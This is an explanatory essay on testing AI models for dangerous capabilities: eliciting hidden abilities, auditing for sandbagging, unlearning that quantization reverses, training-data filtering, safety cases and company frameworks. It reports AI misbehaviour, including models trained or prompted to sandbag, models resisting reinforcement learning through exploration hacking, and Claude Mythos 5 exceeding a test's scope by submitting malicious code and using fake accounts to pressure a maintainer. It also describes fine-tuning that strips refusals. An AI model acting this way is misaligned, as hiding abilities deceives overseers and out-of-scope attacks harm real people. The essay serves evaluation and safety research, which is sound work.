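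Using the method for a dangerous ability would be harder. The tester needs hundreds of training examples for that ability and several saved versions of the model. Fine-tuning may also work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills. The formula also uses pre-training loss to represent the whole model, but reinforcement learning now makes models with the same pre-training loss perform very differently.

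Follow-up work has found that chance affects whether and when a model acquires an ability. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) compared ten small models at each size that differed only in their random starting weights. The same ability appeared at different points in training, and never appeared in some of the smallest models. Larger models acquired it earlier on average, but a forecast that is right about the average can still be wrong about an individual model.

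Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tried to predict the timing for each model separately. Models need a certain internal component before they can continue a repeated pattern, and Howe recorded when it formed in 30 small language models. This predicted almost exactly the order in which the models acquired the ability, typically with 15% of training still to go before it appeared. In another test, Howe blocked the ability in ten models. The component still formed in all ten, so watching for it alone would have produced ten false alarms. A stricter signal that combined several parts of the mechanism produced none. To use this method for an ability such as writing exploits, researchers would first have to find out which components the ability depends on.

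## Abilities that have been hidden rather than removed

Training can suppress an ability, so that a model stops showing it even though it is still stored in the parameters. Researchers sometimes do this on purpose to check whether testers can find the ability. Developers do it when they train a model to refuse harmful requests or try to make it forget dangerous facts (unlearning). A model might also hide an ability by sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test.

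In all these cases, a tester can measure how little further training brings the ability back.

### Models locked with a password

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues built models whose hidden ability they could measure. They trained a capable model to give strong answers when the prompt contained a particular password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. The usual password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" at the start and end of the prompt. Most of the training prompts without it contained a wrong password, so that only the right one would work.

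The finished model seemed poor at the locked task, such as programming or mathematics, but did much better with the password, so the ability was still there. The team then tried to recover the ability without the password. Solved examples in the prompt and simple jailbreaks did not help, and guessed passwords helped only when they were very close to the real one.

Fine-tuning worked far better. On tasks with long answers, such as writing a program, one good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, required a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that more were needed because a one-letter answer contains less information than a full solution and is easier to memorise.

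Poor demonstrations recovered less, however many the team used. Locked models trained on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, did better than Llama 7B but often stayed far below their true ability. This weakens some real tests. Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude, a method that could miss whatever the new model did better than the old one.

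Unlocking also spread from one subject to others. In one experiment, the team locked a model on several subjects and then fine-tuned it on 512 demonstrations from only one. Average performance across all the subjects usually rose about as much as when the demonstrations came from every subject. Unlocking spread between programming and mathematics, and even between subjects with different passwords. This could help testers who have no demonstrations of a particular dangerous task. However, demonstrations from a subject the team had never locked were not very effective.

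The team tried reinforcement learning for tasks where nobody can write a good demonstration but a program can mark the answers. In one version, the model wrote 640 answers per round and the team fine-tuned it on the best 64. This recovered most of the hidden programming ability, provided that the locked model still got some answers right. It did worse in mathematics when the locked model imitated a model that could solve hardly any of the problems. If the locked model had learned to output random tokens, reinforcement learning recovered nothing, because there were no correct answers to reward.

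Abilities that researchers did not hide on purpose may be harder to recover. Greenblatt's team had trained the models to perform well with the password, which may have made the strong behaviour unusually easy to recover. To test a related concern, they trained tiny models on a toy task with the lock in place from the start. These models needed two to four times as many demonstrations as models locked by later fine-tuning, but still only a small number.

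*The Elicitation Game* (2025) hid abilities more deeply by disrupting the model's internal processing of the task. Prompting could recover the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning recovered the ability to write code. A tester who can only send prompts might therefore conclude that a model lacks an ability that anyone with the weights could restore.

### A game of finding the sandbaggers

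In these experiments, the researchers knew there was a hidden ability to find. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues at AISI and two other organisations instead had a red team prepare five models and asked a blue team to identify which ones were sandbagging and on which tasks.

Two models, Cedar and Oak, were sandbagging. The red team had trained each of them from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to imitate an 8-billion-parameter one unless a hidden trigger appeared in the prompt. Cedar imitated the smaller model on many tasks, while Oak did so only on hacking puzzles. The other three models were harmless. To cause false alarms, the red team gave two of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages. The third, Yew, was a copy of the small Llama model with extra layers that did nothing, so it looked like a larger model that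 was performing badly.

The blue team first spent 160 person-hours reading the models' answers, trying prompts and examining their internal activity. In a second phase of 80 person-hours, it could also fine-tune the models. The table shows the blue team's estimate of the probability that each model was sandbagging. An estimate counted as correct if it was at least 90% for a sandbagger or at most 50% for a harmless model.

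| Model | Sandbagging? | Estimate before fine-tuning | Estimate after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Yes, on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Yes, on hacking puzzles | 93% | 49% |
| Maple | No | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | No | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | No | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second, which is worse than tossing a coin for each. It caught one of the two sandbaggers in each phase, but raised false alarms on all three harmless models in the first and on two of them in the second. The team's estimates may overstate its confidence, because the 90% rule gave it a reason to exaggerate. Taylor and colleagues also warn against calculating general detection rates from one blue team and ten models, five of which came from an easier practice game.

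Reading the answers did not expose Cedar because its mistakes looked just like those of a weaker model. An automated reviewer flagged Baobab's score of almost exactly 50% on science questions as a possible sign that the model was trying to look neither weak nor strong. Prompting was also unreliable, since some harmless models gained more from it than Cedar did. The blue team had better results with probes, simple classifiers meant to detect deception from the models' internal activity. Cedar's probe scores were clearly higher, but double negatives also raised the scores, and the team did not trust the probes enough to rely on them.

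Fine-tuning was the most useful method. Training repeatedly on one correct solution to a task fully restored Cedar's performance. The team ran out of time to do this for Oak on the hacking puzzles, but a later check showed that it would have worked there too. Training on one task also improved Cedar's results on most others, but this did not work on Oak, which sandbagged on only one task. Training the models not to refuse requests had no effect because the sandbagging models gave wrong answers instead of refusing.

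A large gain did not prove that a model was sandbagging. Baobab gained 10 percentage points on science questions from the same kind of training. At noughts and crosses, most models improved to nearly 100% because the opponent always played the same way, so a model could copy the winning moves. Even for a real sandbagger, the gain could be larger than the hidden ability. Oak's score on hacking puzzles rose by about 35 points after training on one solution but by only 13 with its password, so most of the gain from training went beyond the ability that the password restored.

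Fine-tuning was therefore better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. That is enough for a developer who only needs to know how dangerous the model could be, but less useful to an auditor who needs to know whether the model has been sandbagging.

More capable models might resist such training, at least when it uses reinforcement learning, by never attempting the task properly, which leaves no success to reward. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, trained models to hold back in this way. The models resisted reinforcement learning on biosecurity and AI research tasks while still doing well on related ones. Current leading models also sometimes reasoned explicitly about holding back when they had enough information about their training. The study is weaker evidence of a present danger, because the models that resisted had first been trained to do so.

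### Unlearning

Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the model, and a jailbreak or fine-tuning may bring it out. Unlearning methods try to remove the knowledge by training the model further, for example on wrong answers. But a model that no longer gives a fact may still store it. Retraining the model on the same fact doesn't show whether the fact was removed, because the retraining could teach it again.

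Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, solved this problem with facts that reveal almost nothing about one another, such as the years of unrelated events. They made a model unlearn all the facts, retrained it on four-fifths of them and tested it on the rest. If it improved on the rest, the knowledge must still have been there. They reported a recovery rate based on accuracy on the facts left out of the retraining:

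recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

For facts from pre-training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with all three unlearning methods. Retraining used only 628 questions. In these tests, the unlearning was mild enough to preserve most of the model's other knowledge. Retraining often recovered the facts even after unlearning strong enough to seriously damage the model in other areas.

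The recovery rate somewhat overstates how much knowledge came back, because guessing gets a quarter of four-option questions right. Suppose the original model scores 65% and the unlearned model scores 57% after retraining. The recovery rate is 88% (57/65). Subtracting the 25% expected from guessing from both scores lowers it to 80% (32/40), which is still most of the original model's knowledge.

The results were different for facts the model had learned more recently. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned a model on random birth years for made-up people and then tried to remove that information. With two of the three methods, the recovery rate was below 35%, so most of the information was probably gone. They suspect that fine-tuning makes shallower changes that are easier to reverse. If so, an experiment that teaches a model new facts and then erases them will make unlearning look more effective than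 it is on knowledge from pre-training.

A low recovery rate does not prove that the facts were removed, since different facts could be hidden in separate parts of the model. The method is also hard to apply to skills such as programming, which don't divide easily into unrelated pieces.

Knowledge that a model has supposedly forgotten sometimes returns without any retraining. To run a model on cheaper hardware, people often store its weights with fewer digits, a process called quantization. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) found that this can restore much of the lost knowledge. In one example, the model's retention of that knowledge returned to about 89%.

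Rounding a model's weights to lower precision can restore knowledge that unlearning seemed to remove, because unlearning usually changes the weights very little, to avoid harming other abilities. If it changes a weight from 0.52 to 0.54, for example, rounding to one decimal place turns both values into 0.5, and the change disappears. A developer could test the full-precision model, find that the dangerous knowledge seems to be gone, and publish the weights. Ordinary users could then restore the knowledge by accident when they round them.

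### Leaving knowledge out of pre-training

Developers can try to avoid this problem by keeping the knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered documents related to biological threats out of the training text for models with 6.9 billion parameters. Their strictest filter removed about 8% of the pre-training documents. Filtering used less than 1% of the total training computation, and the team saw no harm to the models' unrelated abilities.

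The team measured the missing knowledge with questions on related but harmless biology. A model could score 46% on the original benchmark just by always choosing the longest answer, so the team left out questions that other models could answer from the answer options alone, and also ran a version without options.

The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out of their training data. Earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps. One such safeguard was circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of chosen topics. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid it but had no effect on the filtered models' scores. This is good evidence that the filtered models lacked the knowledge and that circuit breaking had only hidden it.

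Filtering training data does not help much when someone supplies the missing information in the prompt. On 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, the filtered models did well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Circuit breaking made models worse at using such text, so the two methods complement each other. No combination of defenses withstood fine-tuning and supplied text when both were used at once.

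A model with a search tool might find the missing text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could use the same search tool, so the model would add little. That is a fair reply when the danger comes from looking up a fact, but less reassuring if the model can also explain the text to a novice or combine it with other sources.

Filtering may also work less well for other types of model. In October 2026, AISI reported that filtering was effective and selective in open-weight protein models, which work with biological data instead of ordinary text, but that it was not necessarily durable against fine-tuning.

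### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Bengio and colleagues note that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove an open-weight model's safeguards, so the main concern is highly motivated attackers. OpenAI tried to act as such an attacker before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with expert staff and millions of dollars to spend on computation, but without the means to train a similar model from scratch. They used reinforcement learning first to stop the larger gpt-oss model from refusing unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to almost zero, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained one version on biology tasks with a web browser and another on 264 hacking puzzles.

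The clearest case of suppressed ability came from a set of long-form questions about biological threats. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, but the fine-tuned model scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%. A tester who treated refusals as failures would have concluded that the released model knew nothing about the subject. The fine-tuned model still did worse than experts, however, at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

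Fine-tuning made little difference to the model's hacking performance. The score on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and no version broke into any of five simulated networks without hints. The original model had never refused these tasks, so fine-tuning had no refusals to remove. Most of its failures came from problems such as poor time management and giving up too early. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional-level ones at least once.

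OpenAI used its closed model o3 as the main comparison because it had judged o3 below its threshold for high risk. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the others. In tests with SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 overall and 3 to 5 points better than the open-weight DeepSeek R1 with a browser. It did worse than o3 at hacking. OpenAI concluded that the release might add slightly to biological risk but would not substantially advance what was already possible.

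The comparison with other open-weight models was uneven, because OpenAI fine-tuned only its own. With the same training, DeepSeek R1 might have matched or beaten gpt-oss, and the release would then have added even less risk. But that would also mean open-weight models were already more dangerous than their scores suggested. Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that a series of releases could reach a dangerous level even if each one added little.

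OpenAI may also have missed the worst case. Its agents used simple scaffolds, and its training data was small and contained no previously unknown flaws in real software. It did not try further pre-training on the hazardous text it had filtered out. OpenAI also had an interest in a result that supported releasing the model. It sensibly kept the fine-tuned weights private, so outsiders can't check those exact models, but they can fine-tune the public version and see whether they get higher scores.

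OpenAI roughly halved the amount of some biology data in gpt-oss's pre-training, yet the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, which has similar general abilities and had no such reduction. This doesn't contradict the results in *Deep Ignorance*, because a model can still learn a fact from half as many documents, and O'Brien's team tried to remove all such documents.

Newer open-weight models are closer to the best closed ones. In July 2026, AISI reported that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on hacking tests as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. AISI and its US counterpart also jointly assessed another open-weight model, Kimi K3, that month and found that it was behind the leading US closed models on hacking. OpenAI's argument for releasing gpt-oss depended on a closed model that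 the company considered below the danger threshold. A developer could not use that argument for an open-weight model that matched a closed model above the threshold.

### Do models sandbag without training to do so?

Cedar and Oak underperformed because the red team had trained them to. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) reports that van der Weij and colleagues got leading models to do badly on selected tests just by instructing them to. This shows that the models can sandbag, but not that they would do so unprompted.

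Other experiments gave models a reason to underperform. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which models did worse after a prompt led them to believe that a high score would lead to unlearning or shutdown. Meinke and colleagues reported in 2024 that some models underperformed strategically without being told to. That is the closest of these results to spontaneous sandbagging, but Taylor and colleagues point out that it came from crafted scenarios. None of these experiments caught a model hiding a dangerous ability in an ordinary test before release, and the blue team's false alarms suggest that such a case would also be hard to recognise.

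A score below chance is one possible sign of sandbagging. Psychologists use this idea to identify people who fake memory loss. On a test with four options per question, someone who knows nothing gets about 25% right. A person who gets 10 out of 100 has probably recognised many of the right answers and avoided them, since guessing would produce a score that low only about once in 7,000 tests.

The sign did not appear when *Below-Chance Blindness* told small language models to underperform. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) explains that Llama-3-8B mostly chose answers in particular positions. If the correct answers are spread evenly, always choosing the same position scores 25%, the same as guessing. A tester could look for an unusual preference for some positions, but a more capable model might imitate both a normal score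 and a normal pattern of answers. Cedar showed that a model can learn to imitate a weaker one convincingly.

A model's stated intention to sandbag does not prove that it did. *In-Context Environments* used prompts designed to make models more aware that they were in a test, and the models underperformed more. On programming tasks, though, some models wrote in their reasoning that they intended to do badly and then produced correct code. Someone who read only the reasoning would have wrongly counted these as cases of hidden ability.

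### Recognising a test and acting on it

Sandbagging means deliberately hiding an ability, and a model can recognise that it is in a test without doing this. It may behave as it would elsewhere, or it may become more cautious, more reckless or more polite. In an April 2026 post, AISI called test recognition an important limitation of its own work, because any change in behaviour could make its results less reliable.

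An incident during AISI's hacking tests in 2026 shows why these cases need separate evidence. The task was to retrieve hidden text from a simulated network. Internet access was on, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. In the most serious case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. AISI found that no real-world harm resulted.

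In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) repeated the situation in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the test, but its justifications were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where it answered that an attack would harm real people when the researchers asked it directly.

The model's stated belief that the targets were simulated may therefore have had little influence on its actions. Either way, it openly displayed a dangerous ability while believing it was in a test, which is the opposite of sandbagging.

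AISI (2026) also found that newer Claude models attacked less often in this scenario and more often said they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or test recognition explains the improvement. If test recognition explains it, the newer models might attack more often when they see no signs of a test.

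Neither explanation implies that the newer models are hiding an ability, because the attack rate measures propensity, not capability. A difference in scores alone wouldn't show that a model is hiding an ability either. If a model solves 30% of tasks when it says it is being tested and 50% when it doesn't, it might be sandbagging, or the harder tasks might look more artificial and so lead it to say this more often.

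To separate these explanations, a tester could run the same tasks with and without signs that the model is being tested. If the score stayed lower with the signs present, the tester could fine-tune the model on a few good solutions and see how much of the difference disappeared. The tester would also need to give the same training to a model known not to be sandbagging, because the training can improve that model's score too.

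## Can a failed test show that a model lacks a capability?

Sandbagging is only one reason a model can fail at something it can do. A developer who wants to release a model because it failed the dangerous-capability tests has to rule out the other reasons too. One way is to write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the UK formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965.

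Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, set out what a developer would have to establish to use the inability argument for an AI model. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked through the argument for hacking. Their versions come to roughly five premises:

1. The test tasks stand in for the danger, so a model that fails them could not cause the harm.
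2. The testers tried at least as hard to bring out the ability as anyone who will use the model.
3. The model did not hold back.
4. The model that the developer releases is the one that the testers examined.
5. Enhancements made before the next test will not exceed the safety margin.

If all five are true, the model cannot do the dangerous task when deployed. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a similar argument but warns that it might not be sufficient or sound, even for near-term systems.

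Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as true or false, but suggest that developers could give each one a probability. If each of the five premises independently had a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be only 59%. At 99% each, it would be 95%. If a premise is false, the tests haven't shown that the model lacks a dangerous ability, though it may still lack it.

How much a failed test should change anyone's mind depends on how often the testers would have found the ability if the model had it. Let p be the probability, before the test, that the model has the ability, and let d be the chance that the testers would find it. If a model without the ability always fails, then

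P(model has the ability, given that it failed) = p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

Suppose the probability that a model has a capability, p, is 30% before testing. If testers have an 80% chance of finding the capability when it is present (d), a failed test lowers the probability to 8%. If d is only 30%, the probability is still 23%. METR recommends trying the whole test procedure on a well-understood model such as GPT-4, and suggests also trying it on a password-locked one. A team that did this with several password-locked models would get a rough estimate of d.

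### Tasks that stand in for the danger

Testers use safer proxy tasks instead of carrying out real attacks to find out what a model can do. Goemans and colleagues start from a specific threat, such as a person with no security training who uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. They then choose hacking puzzles that require the same skills. The developer has to show that this person, with the model's help, can't match the score of a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next level of attacker.

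They advise developers to test at least the easiest routes to harm, because a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. But AISI observes that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly, and easily completes others that people find hard. A model could therefore fail on the supposedly easy route and succeed on a supposedly harder one that nobody tested.

A model can also fail a long task for reasons that have little to do with the ability that matters. AISI's second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", focuses on operational technology, the systems that control industrial equipment. When AISI first tested Claude Mythos Preview, the model could not complete the attack on this network because it got stuck on the parts involving ordinary computer systems. AISI noted that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. An attacker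 who already knew how to get past the ordinary computers might have found the model useful.

Developers also have a commercial reason to choose tasks on which their model does badly. Goemans and colleagues recommend having outside experts check the choice of tasks and running experiments with people to establish what the scores mean. They also recommend testing the model in more than one way, for example as an assistant to people and as an agent working alone. Testers can learn more from a long task if they start the model beyond the point where it got stuck.

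Such checks can't prove that the testers thought of every route. They are most convincing when the model also fails at simple steps that every plausible route requires. METR writes in *Resources* that its early tasks, which it designed to measure autonomy, were not closely tied to particular threats and measured something more like general skill in engineering and research.

### Trying as hard as the users will

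A few testers usually have weeks with a model, while millions of users may have years. Clymer and colleagues accept that testers will probably not find the best scaffold for a given task. They ask only that testers be "sufficiently competitive" with the people who might misuse the model.

METR's elicitation guidelines turn this into a procedure. The testers first give the model basic fine-tuning and the best tools and scaffold available. They run it on the development tasks, read the failed runs and sort the causes of failure into three groups:

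| Cause of failure | Example | What the testers do |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious: easy to fix, and the same fix works on nearly all tasks | A bug cuts off part of the instructions | Fix it wherever it appears, even in the final test |
| Real: no obvious fix | The model reasons incorrectly about a difficult technical concept | Try to improve it on the development tasks, then let any remaining failures count |
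| Tradeoff: easy to fix for one task, but the fix may do harm on others | The agent checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Treat it in either of the two ways above |

The testers repeat this until they have addressed every major type of failure, or until they have addressed the five most important causes and new ones keep appearing. They then run the final test on separate tasks. An outside reviewer can read the records of those runs and check whether the testers grouped each failure correctly.

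Telling a spurious failure from a real one takes judgement, but METR offers some signs. If a spurious failure comes from the model's habits, an attentive person with no expertise in the subject should be able to notice and correct it. The mistake should also recur in the same direction, such as always assuming that the task is easier than it is.

This lets outsiders check the claim "we tried hard". When METR published the guidelines, it had not yet run a full evaluation this way, and it called them "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". It also warns in its *Resources* that testers may underestimate a model if an easily fixable limit never shows up as a specific failure. That seems to have happened with ARC-AGI-3, where ARC Prize blamed the models' thinking and overlooked how the scaffold handled memory.

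UK AISI's protocol for elicitation experiments is a checklist meant to make them more reliable. Researchers establish a baseline, run a pilot study, plan their analysis and keep test answers from leaking into the setup. They also fix glaring failures and try the known ways of improving a prompt. They report which attempts helped and which didn't, so that other teams don't repeat the failed ones. AISI treats the more creative parts of elicitation as "evolving norms".

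How much effort is enough depends on the attacker, so neither document can settle it. Goemans and colleagues think limited elicitation may be sufficient when the threat comes from unskilled people. For sophisticated attackers, they want testers to combine tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning until further work brings diminishing returns. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, similarly required researchers to use enough resources "to extrapolate to realistic attackers" and to test models without the safety training that could obscure their abilities. OpenAI applied the same idea to a well-funded attacker in its worst-case test of gpt-oss.

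Some attackers have resources that no tester can match. A government might fine-tune a model on a private database of software flaws, and people who discover a better scaffold may keep it secret. Goemans and colleagues propose setting the danger threshold conservatively, so that a moderate improvement in the real world does not take the model past it.

Testers can also fail to use freely available methods. In October 2024, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as step-by-step prompting or choosing the best of several answers. It judged the risk that it had substantially underestimated capabilities to be low, and began to track such gaps systematically. Anthropic omitted these simple methods despite having a written testing policy, which is a good reason for outside review.

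### A model that holds back

Goemans and colleagues wrote in 2024 that leading models were very unlikely to be able to sandbag. They expected fine-tuning to expose sandbagging, because a model could resist such training only after a sudden and significant jump in ability. Later experiments with models deliberately prepared to sandbag have made this less certain.

Clymer and colleagues prefer fine-tuning on human demonstrations to reinforcement learning, which can only strengthen behaviour that the model already tries. Fine-tuning on demonstrations can also fail if they are too few or too similar, if the training goes wrong for technical reasons, or if the model can do the task only by a different method from the one demonstrated. Using both kinds of training covers more of these possible failures than using either alone.

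Goemans and colleagues consider sandbagging less relevant when the only concern is misuse by people. One possible reason is that a model that deliberately underperforms in tests may also underperform for criminals. This reason is weaker if the model underperforms only when it recognises a test.

Sandbagging is probably not why most models fail dangerous-capability tests today, but that assumption gets harder to defend as models become more capable. Anthropic currently recommends that developers whose models can automate AI research consider whether those models have manipulated much of the key evidence about their own safety.

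### Releasing the model that the testers examined

In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts and had failed "Cooling Tower". AISI then received a version saved later in the model's development. It completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10.

The difference on "The Last Ones" could be luck. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would do at least this much better about 18% of the time, given nine successes in 20 combined attempts. Luck is a less plausible explanation for the result on "Cooling Tower". If the first version had also had a 30% chance on each attempt, it would have failed all ten attempts only about 3% of the time.

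AISI concludes that capability can jump notably without the release of a new model. If a developer had cited the first result as evidence that Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, the claim would have been true of the weights tested but false of the next set, which had the same name.

The simplest solution is to test the exact version that will be released, but careful testing takes weeks and developers often continue training the model during that time. A reasonable compromise is to run the full set of tests on an early version and repeat the most important ones on the final version. The test report should identify the version of the weights, the tools and the token budget, so that readers know what was tested.

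A model can also change after release if the developer adds a browser or a longer memory, or lets customers fine-tune it. Clymer and colleagues imagine a model that keeps learning from its users. It can't work out how to make a biological weapon during testing, but it infers the missing steps after training on hundreds of conversations with biology professors. The developer of such a model has to keep testing it for as long as it is in use.

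### How large a safety margin has to be

A safety margin is the distance between a model's test score and the level at which it would become dangerous. Clymer and colleagues suggest measuring it with a series of increasingly difficult tasks, ending in the dangerous one. A model that can do only the easiest tasks has a larger margin than one that fails only the last.

METR's example protocol for testing autonomous abilities gives the distance a number. It sorts tasks into levels, each covering tasks about four times as long as the level below. Testers calculate the success rate at each level and add the rates to get a total, L. The model's score in hours is

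H = 4^L / 60

Suppose a model succeeds on 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% of the tasks at five successive levels and on none of the longer ones. Then L is 3.34 and H is about 1.7 hours. Adding 1 to L multiplies H by four.

METR suggested that a score below one hour made a substantial risk of catastrophe unlikely, even if the developer then scaled up the model fourfold. It called this "a very conservative bound". Leading models probably now score far above one hour. Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest hacking tasks on every attempt, using only 2.5 million tokens per task. Each of these tasks takes an expert eight hours or more.

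The margin has to last until the developer can act on the next test. If enhancements multiply a model's effective training computation by g each year (the compute-equivalent gain), and T is the time in years from one test until the developer has acted on the next, then

required margin = g^T

Suppose the developer retests after six months, takes one month to run the tests and another to add safeguards. T is then eight months, or two-thirds of a year. At the tenfold yearly growth that Lifland and colleagues tentatively estimated, the margin would have to be about 4.6-fold. At their highest rate, fortyfold, it would have to be about 12-fold. A sixfold margin would be enough at the first rate but not the second.

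Anthropic once had a sixfold margin as an actual rule. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and the text of version 2.2 show how its requirements changed:

| Version | Elicitation | Margin | Retesting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Use 1% of computation for elicitation | Sixfold | Every three months |
| 2.2 (May 2025) | Match realistic attackers, with basic fine-tuning as a minimum | "Sufficiently" far below the threshold, with informal forecasts of later gains | After a fourfold increase in effective computation or six months of enhancements |
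| 3.4 (July 2026) | Put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk | No number | A risk report every three to six months, plus extra analyses when certain more capable models appear |

Anthropic removed the sixfold margin in October 2024 because the science was not mature enough to predict how large the margin should be. It also admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the margin. It lengthened the interval between tests because testing every three months left teams too little time to improve their methods. Both reasons are fair, but an outsider can check "sixfold" more easily than "sufficiently far", even when the number is partly a guess.

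A developer of a closed model can keep the margin small by testing often and withdrawing the model if necessary. Goemans and colleagues point out that the developer of an open-weight model cannot withdraw it, because other people have copies. T in the formula then has no upper limit, so the margin would have to cover every enhancement that anyone ever applies to the weights, and nobody knows in advance how large those gains will become.

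### What companies and laws require

In its current policy, Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. It relies instead on public reports in which it must explain its reasoning. It must publish a risk analysis when it publicly releases a model that it considers "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. For some internal models, it must do so within 30 days of determining that they could pose significantly greater risks. Anthropic decides what counts as significant. External review is compulsory only if the trust that helps oversee the company requests it, or if a report covers a model able to automate AI research and its public version omits important information.

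The burden of proof has also changed. Under version 2.2, if Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it had to treat the model as having crossed it. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the original policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. The current version still calls for developers to make a strong argument that their models are safe, but mainly as a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following all these recommendations alone, though it promises to delay development in some circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead.

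The current version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* reports that OpenAI treats the result of any one-time attempt to elicit a model's abilities as a lower bound. The company plans to run automated tests often and more rigorous "Deep Dives" less often. But a lower bound does not establish how much more the model might be able to do, so OpenAI still has to decide how large a margin to allow. Sandbagging is one of its research categories, for which it is still developing threat models and ways to elicit the ability.

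Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, is built around Critical Capability Levels, the company's name for its danger thresholds. Google DeepMind (2025) describes early-warning evaluations and says it applies protections before a model reaches these levels, which serves the same purpose as a safety margin. Version 3.1 adds Tracked Capability Levels in certain areas. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent review, considers this an improvement but finds that the framework still relies on the company's own judgement, with limited external accountability.

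All three companies have policies on how often to test, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. A stated frequency is easier to check than a promise of adequate effort, but it doesn't show how good the tests are.

Vague wording is common in the industry. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 company frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because it used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. These scores are for written commitments, so a company may do more in practice than it has promised. They also predate the current Anthropic and Google DeepMind frameworks.

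The European Union and California now have rules that refer to these frameworks. Developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks can demonstrate compliance with the EU's AI Act by signing its Code of Practice. The code requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified risk management criteria. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, which must also cover models they use internally. A developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues say it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

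The EU code and SB 53 treat vague commitments differently. Under the EU code, the criteria come from outside the company, so regulators have a basis for asking for more. The fines that Stelling and colleagues describe under SB 53 depend on what the company has promised, so a violation would be much harder to establish if the company promised "significant effort" than if it committed to a sixfold margin. OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework in May 2026 explaining how its practices fit both sets of rules, but said that the *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

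### When more elicitation stops being useful

If testers can train a model without limit, almost any model will eventually look dangerous. The result might apply only to an attacker who doesn't exist, because someone with the money and skill to teach a weak model a dangerous ability could often start from a stronger one. A test that assumes a government's resources is also a poor guide to what a teenager with a chatbot could do.

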